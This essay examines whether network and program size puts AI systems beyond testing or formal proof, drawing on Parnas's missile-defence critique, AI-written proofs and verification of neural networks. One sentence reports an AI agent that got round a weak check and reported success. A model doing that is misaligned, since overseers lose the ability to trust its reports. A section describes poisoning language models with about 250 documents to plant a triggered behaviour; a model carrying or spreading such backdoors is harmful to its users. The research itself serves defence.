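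On easy questions, the errors that remain in larger models look more like software faults, in that a model gets particular questions wrong repeatedly. On hard questions, the failures look more like accidents. I would not read too much into the rising share of variance, since improvement alone can cause it. In the formula for coding tests, variance's share of the error on a single test equals p, the probability that the model passes it. A model that goes from passing one time in ten to five times in ten therefore moves from 10 to 50 per cent variance while its error nearly halves.

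In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. Averaging several attempts at a question divides the variance by the number of attempts but does not change the bias. This is easy to do for a quiz question, but not when an agent takes an action it cannot undo, such as sending a refund.

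### Corrupted data

A deliberately planted behaviour is the closest thing in a network to a dormant software fault, because it stays hidden until a particular phrase appears in the input. We can also say where it came from, which is rarely possible for other failures. If planting one required corrupting a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be harder to corrupt, since they learn from more data.

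*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the corrupted documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens. Further training on clean data weakened the planted behaviour somewhat.

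Networks with more parameters were no easier to corrupt with the same number of bad documents, which goes against the size argument. But extra data gave no protection, and a larger collection has more places where a few hundred bad documents could get in unnoticed. The size argument therefore applies here to the training data, much as it applies to a program in which one wrong line can hide among millions. Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour, and their largest model is small by current standards, so the number of documents needed may be different for more complicated behaviours or much larger models.

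### Holding everything else fixed

Larger networks fail less often on average and on most of the tasks in these studies. There is much less evidence about rare failures. Models with lower average error still fail on some easy questions, and none of these studies shows whether increasing size reduces failures that happen once in 100,000 uses as quickly as it reduces common ones.

To test whether larger networks fail more often, experimenters would train a series of networks that differ only in their number of parameters, using the same tokens, further training and instructions for each. They would train each size several times with different random starting values, because two runs of the same code can give different networks. Computation grows with parameters times tokens, so larger networks trained on the same tokens also use more computation. To hold computation fixed, they would need a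 second series in which the larger networks learn from fewer tokens. The GPT-3 models that Zhou and colleagues tested resemble the first series, but with one model at each size.

The test questions should come from a source that nobody has filtered for questions that models get wrong, and the scoring should separate refusals from wrong answers. The test would need a great many questions. If one network fails once in 10,000 questions and another half as often, a million questions each would produce about 100 failures and 50. Chance would typically shift that difference by about 12, so the experiment could tell the two networks apart. Failures that happen once in a billion uses would take too many tests to measure, whatever the size of the network. Random questions also would not reveal a planted behaviour, because they would almost never contain the phrase that triggers it.

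## Whether size puts a system out of reach of proof

Testing cannot establish very low failure rates, and nobody can read through a system with billions of parts. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, so it might succeed where testing and reading fail. In one of the eight essays from 1985, Parnas explained why formal verification would not make the missile defence software trustworthy, and size was a large part of his explanation.

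The programs Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long and did neatly defined mathematical tasks. Proof-checking programs could handle only software several orders of magnitude smaller than battle management software. He also considered long proofs unreliable if only their authors had read them, and he expected this of any proof about the missile software. There was no specification to prove the software against, and if somebody wrote one, it might be wrong or incomplete, so a program that met it might still let the warheads through. Parnas added that the available methods worked badly for programs that run at the same time and share memory. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure.

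### The cost of a proof by hand

An operating system's kernel controls which programs may use the processor and which memory each may access. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the C code of a small kernel, seL4, meets its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, the proof had 200,000 lines, and the work took 20 person-years. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, gives 12 person-years and about $350 per line of code, or roughly $3 million in all. The 12 person-years probably leave out work on the general proof tools the team built along the way.

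CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code specifies. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the developers of Dafny, a language for verified programs, puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. The compiler and proofs total about 100,000 lines and took about six person-years.

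Both programs are far longer than the ones Parnas knew of, but the work a proof takes grows quickly. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that in 2015 Daniel Matichuk and colleagues compared the lengths of statements and their proofs in seL4 and the largest software projects in a public archive, and found that proof length grows with the square of statement length. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that an earlier study of seL4 found that effort rises in proportion to proof length. Together, the two results suggest that a specification ten times as long needs about a hundred times the work.

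A missile defence program of ten million lines would be about 1,150 times the length of seL4. If the length of a specification is proportional to the length of the code, a single proof of the whole program would take roughly 20 × 1,150², or about 26 million person-years. If engineers could divide the program into 1,150 parts of seL4's size and prove each separately, the proofs would take about 23,000 person-years. The larger figure is only a guide, because Matichuk's team studied much shorter statements, but the difference explains why *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* recommends small modules with narrow interfaces. The reduction depends on the interfaces staying simple, and Parnas thought that the surprises in large programs came from interactions between modules.

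A proof also has to change when the program does. The seL4 team needed about a person-year to repair its proofs after adding one feature to the kernel. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted this kind of trouble in 1979, writing that a "sufficiently fanatical researcher" might spend two or three years verifying a program if he could be sure it would not change afterwards. Missile defence software would have changed with every new Soviet countermeasure.

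Proving a small program correct can take little effort. In the student-sized examples of *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023), the specification and proof were about as long as the code and its tests. By 2012, some researchers no longer thought size was the main obstacle to verifying larger programs. In *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, Baumann, Beckert and colleagues judged the verification of large, complex systems feasible and called specification "the new bottleneck".

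### Proofs of millions of lines

Language models have since made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote a complete proof of that theorem in 11 days in 2026. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In October the company Axiom released a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its agents wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. They also found and resolved 34 noteworthy problems in the published argument.

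Agents now write proofs about programs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. The two MIT researchers planned the proof and the specifications in prompts about three times as long as their paper, and Claude wrote most of the detail.

| | Lines of program | Lines of proof | Proof lines per program line | Effort |
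|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 20 person-years |
| CompCert | about 11,000 | about 90,000 | 8 | about 6 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | 102 days |

The ratios are not strictly comparable, because the xv6 proof covers much that the other two leave out. It applies to the compiled instructions running on a detailed model of the processor. It also allows for eight processor cores sharing memory and for a power failure at any moment, which the methods Parnas knew handled poorly. Work on the proof uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel, which was not written with verification in mind. The theorem limits what the console may display when a user types certain commands. It does not guarantee that the system will display anything at all, or that one program cannot leak data to another.

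Verifiers can cover more code by proving less about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. The proofs cover all inputs under 64 megabytes instead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points, took a few weeks, and apply to a simplified model of the computer. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives a total that averages about 750,000 lines per entry point. These proofs rule out crashes and memory errors but not wrong answers, so the faulty leap-year test would pass because it never crashes.

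At xv6's ratio, 10 million lines of missile software would need about 2.4 billion lines of proof, about 13 times as many as Claude wrote for the libraries. That no longer looks out of reach, but the estimate assumes that proof length grows in proportion to program length. If it grew with the square of program length, the proof would run to 3.6 trillion lines. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) gives slight evidence for proportional growth, since it found that the share of theorems its system could prove did not fall as projects grew. But those projects were the server side of web applications, which consist largely of separate operations, and the parts of battle management software would have been much more interdependent.

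### What a checked proof leaves to trust

Nobody has read the 43.1 million lines of the proof about finite simple groups, so Parnas would have called it unreliable. A proof checker removes most of this worry. It is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore does not matter if a language model writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. People still have to trust the checker, the statement it checked and whatever runs underneath the verified program.

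Bugs have turned up both in Lean's compiled code and in the software that Lean programs need in order to run. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) got Lean to accept a few lines as a proof of the theorem. For a one-byte slice of a text at an extremely distant position, Lean's definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave the whole text. That is a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The trick works only in proofs that choose to rely on the compiled code, and Lean will list such assumptions on request. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on none of them. kirancodes' *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the software that Lean programs, including a verified compression program, need in order to run.

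The statement is harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because whole numbers in Lean include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could pass the checker, so the mistake would come to light. But a proof of a true statement would pass even if the statement wasn't what its author meant. The statement about finite simple groups depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the rarest groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong list of groups would most likely have made the theorem false.

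A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong, because the specification may be poor. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One encoder was correct for only a single choice of settings, and one procedure for deriving keys had its data transposed, yet both passed every proof because nobody had specified the properties they broke. In one case an agent got round a weak check and reported success. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) deals with the program that runs nearly all Python code. Python has no precise written definition, so agents copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line and proved things about the copies. They have covered 16 per cent of CPython so far and found 418 bugs, but a copy also reproduces any behaviour that CPython's developers never intended.

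Of Parnas's objections, AI has done least to answer the missing specification. The xv6 proof covers shared memory and power failures, but not the unpredictable damage an enemy would do to a missile defence system's computers. Proofs that nobody reads are now routine. The size limit has moved a long way, although nobody has yet proved a program of 10 million lines correct. *SWE-Proof* (2026) suggests that the difficulty lies in how much the specification covers instead of in program size. Verifying the same one-line repair took 3.5 seconds against a specification that described a single object and 19.9 seconds against one that also described what surrounded it. A specification for missile defence would have to cover an enemy who has not yet decided what to build.

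### Pieces instead of states

A verifier can work directly on a trained network's arithmetic, even though the network has no source code to reason about. Most research on such verification concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Parnas used diodes as his example of a hybrid system, which has several distinct operating states and behaves smoothly within each. He wrote in 1985 that engineers can verify such a system by applying ordinary continuous mathematics to each state in turn. There are usually few enough states for this to work.

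A small ReLU network shows the method. It has the same layout as the nine-parameter network and computes "exclusive or" for inputs a and b:

```
h1  = max(0, a + b)
h2  = max(0, a + b − 1)
out = h1 − 2 × h2
```

Checking two cases is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any a and b from 0 to 1, even though there are infinitely many such inputs. The unit h1 is always on, because a + b is never negative. If h2 is off, then a + b is at most 1, and the output is a + b. If h2 is on, then a + b is at least 1, and the output is a + b − 2(a + b − 1) = 2 − (a + b), which is also at most 1.

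Every ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, which correspond to the states in Parnas's argument. As long as the same units stay on, each unit outputs either zero or its total unchanged, so the network computes one linear formula on a region with flat sides. A network with 300 units could have as many as 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, and like the states of a program, they follow no regular plan.

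Guy Katz and colleagues, then mostly at Stanford, proved in 2017 that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete. This means that no known method avoids time that grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. A sketch of the reason is that a network can contain a logic puzzle. Let each input stand for a claim, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)

is 1 if at least one of the three claims is true and 0 if none is. A few more units can force each input to be exactly 0 or 1, and adding up many such expressions shows how many conditions hold at once. A tool that could always quickly decide whether the total can reach its maximum would also solve every puzzle of this type, along with thousands of equivalent problems.

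Proof is usually easier than in the worst case, as the same researchers showed on a real design. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had replaced its original lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks totalling under 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its direction. Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the networks covering that situation never advise that the way is clear. The tool also found an input that violated another property. A third search, over nearly the whole range of inputs, ran out of time, although the network was no larger than the others.

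### How large a network can be

Verifiers have improved a great deal since. They save most of the work by ruling out cases. If a and b both lie between 0.9 and 1 in the small network, then h2 is on throughout and there is only one case. Units that can go either way need not double the number of cases either, if the tool can bound them. Whatever the inputs, h2 is at least half of a + b − 1, because it is never below that total and never below zero. The output is therefore at most

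(a + b) − 2 × ½ × (a + b − 1) = 1

which proves the property in one step. The best-known tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for a suitable fraction for each undecided unit, and divides the problem into cases only where its bounds are too loose.

Teams compare their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The 2025 round had 25 sets of problems. These still include the aircraft networks, and the best tools now settle nearly all the questions about them within about two minutes each. Other problem sets concern controllers, power grids and database lookups. The networks range from a few thousand parameters to 138 million, the size of the image classifier VGG16. For image networks, the property to prove is usually that the network gives the same answer if every pixel of a given picture changes by no more than a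 small amount.

The increase from 13,000 to 138 million parameters overstates the progress, because the property usually covers only images very close to one picture, where most units never switch. Llama is still about 3,000 times larger than VGG16. Size makes proof harder, since a larger network tends to have more undecided units and its bounds get looser from layer to layer. But as with programs, the effort depends heavily on how wide a range of situations the property covers.

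Verifiers need checking too. Researchers have built networks with known counterexamples hidden in them, and some established verifiers declared those networks safe.

Continuity helps less than Parnas's account of analog systems might suggest. The linear pieces of a network meet without jumps, so it cannot go wrong at a single isolated point as the leap-year test does at 2100. In the small network, changing each input by 0.005 changes the output by at most 0.01, so 10,201 tests on a grid with a spacing of 0.01 would determine the output everywhere to within 0.01. But VGG16 takes 150,528 numbers as input for each picture, and the same grid would need 101^150,528 tests.

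Parnas's engineer relies on small changes in input producing correspondingly small changes in output, but continuity alone does not guarantee this, because a continuous function can be very steep. If each of 126 layers could double the difference between two inputs, the whole network could multiply it by 2^126, or about 10^38. Real networks amplify differences much less than that, but image classifiers sometimes change their answers when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Chatbots raise a further problem because their inputs are words, and text cannot change gradually from "2096" to "2100".

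### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A verifier that works through cases doesn't explain why the network behaves well. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues asked whether such an explanation could make the proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest.

One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16.8 million sequences and count the right answers. With ten numbers in a sequence instead of four, there would be about 10^18 sequences. But a proof can check fewer cases because the networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that got the most attention. It needs to cover only the 64³ = 262,144 combinations of the last number in the sequence, the largest number and one competitor. For each combination, the proof uses the worst effect the remaining numbers could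 have. If the network would still give the right answer, every sequence of that type counts as correct.

The shorter proof does not cover some sequences that the network gets right, so it guarantees a lower accuracy. Checking every sequence showed an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent. The proof based on triples guaranteed about 95 per cent, and a still shorter one guaranteed a little over 80. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network, and for proofs of the same length, a more faithful explanation of the network gave a better guarantee.

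They also found an obstacle to proofs about larger networks. In a typical explanation, a table of weights is a simple pattern plus small leftover noise, and a short proof has to assume the worst case for that noise. If 100 leftovers can each shift a result by 0.01 either way, they usually shift it by about 0.1 in total because they partly cancel, but the proof has to allow for 1.0. These worst-case errors then accumulate from one part of the network to the next.

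Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross used the approach later in 2024 on networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every case and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Proofs they tried to build from two of other researchers' published explanations gave no useful guarantee. Trying to write a compact proof therefore also tests whether somebody has understood a network, and can show that a plausible explanation leaves too much out. In 2026 Katz and colleagues instead used network verifiers to prove that a small circuit inside an image network matches the whole network over a range of inputs. A solution to one of ARC's puzzles is similar to a compact proof, but it can give a good estimate in place of a guarantee.

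### Taking the skill out of the network

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposes a way to avoid this difficulty. A network would learn a skill, and an automatic tool would extract the skill as ordinary code. An AI system would write a proof that the code meets a specification, and a small checker would verify the proof. People would run the code instead of the network. Nobody would have to understand the network or read the proof, however large they were, and the AI system that wrote the proof would not have to be trustworthy.

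The 2026 proofs show that the last steps of this plan can work. The extraction step is much less advanced, since Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues got working code from only about half of their very small networks. Extraction may also not always be possible. A language model stores a great many facts, and code that did the same job would have to contain them too. For recognising a face or judging the tone of a letter, the shortest program might be about as large and as hard to follow as the network.

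Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that nobody has mathematical models of people, bodies or societies accurate enough to turn "this system will not harm anyone" into a statement that a computer could check. Even with such a model, someone would have to measure the state of the world precisely enough to apply it. Parnas made the same objection about specifications, and making proofs easier to produce does not answer it. The objection is weaker for narrow jobs such as sorting records or encrypting messages, where people can write down what they want.

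For those jobs, extraction may also be unnecessary. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary coding agents now prove whole lemmas from verified programs better than systems designed for the purpose. An agent that can do this can also write a program from scratch and prove it. That program will have a length in lines, a specification and a proof, like any other verified program. The proof does not involve the billions of parameters that helped to write the program. Those parameters matter again when people want the network itself to do the job, as with a chatbot or a sensor that has to tell warheads from decoys nobody has seen before.
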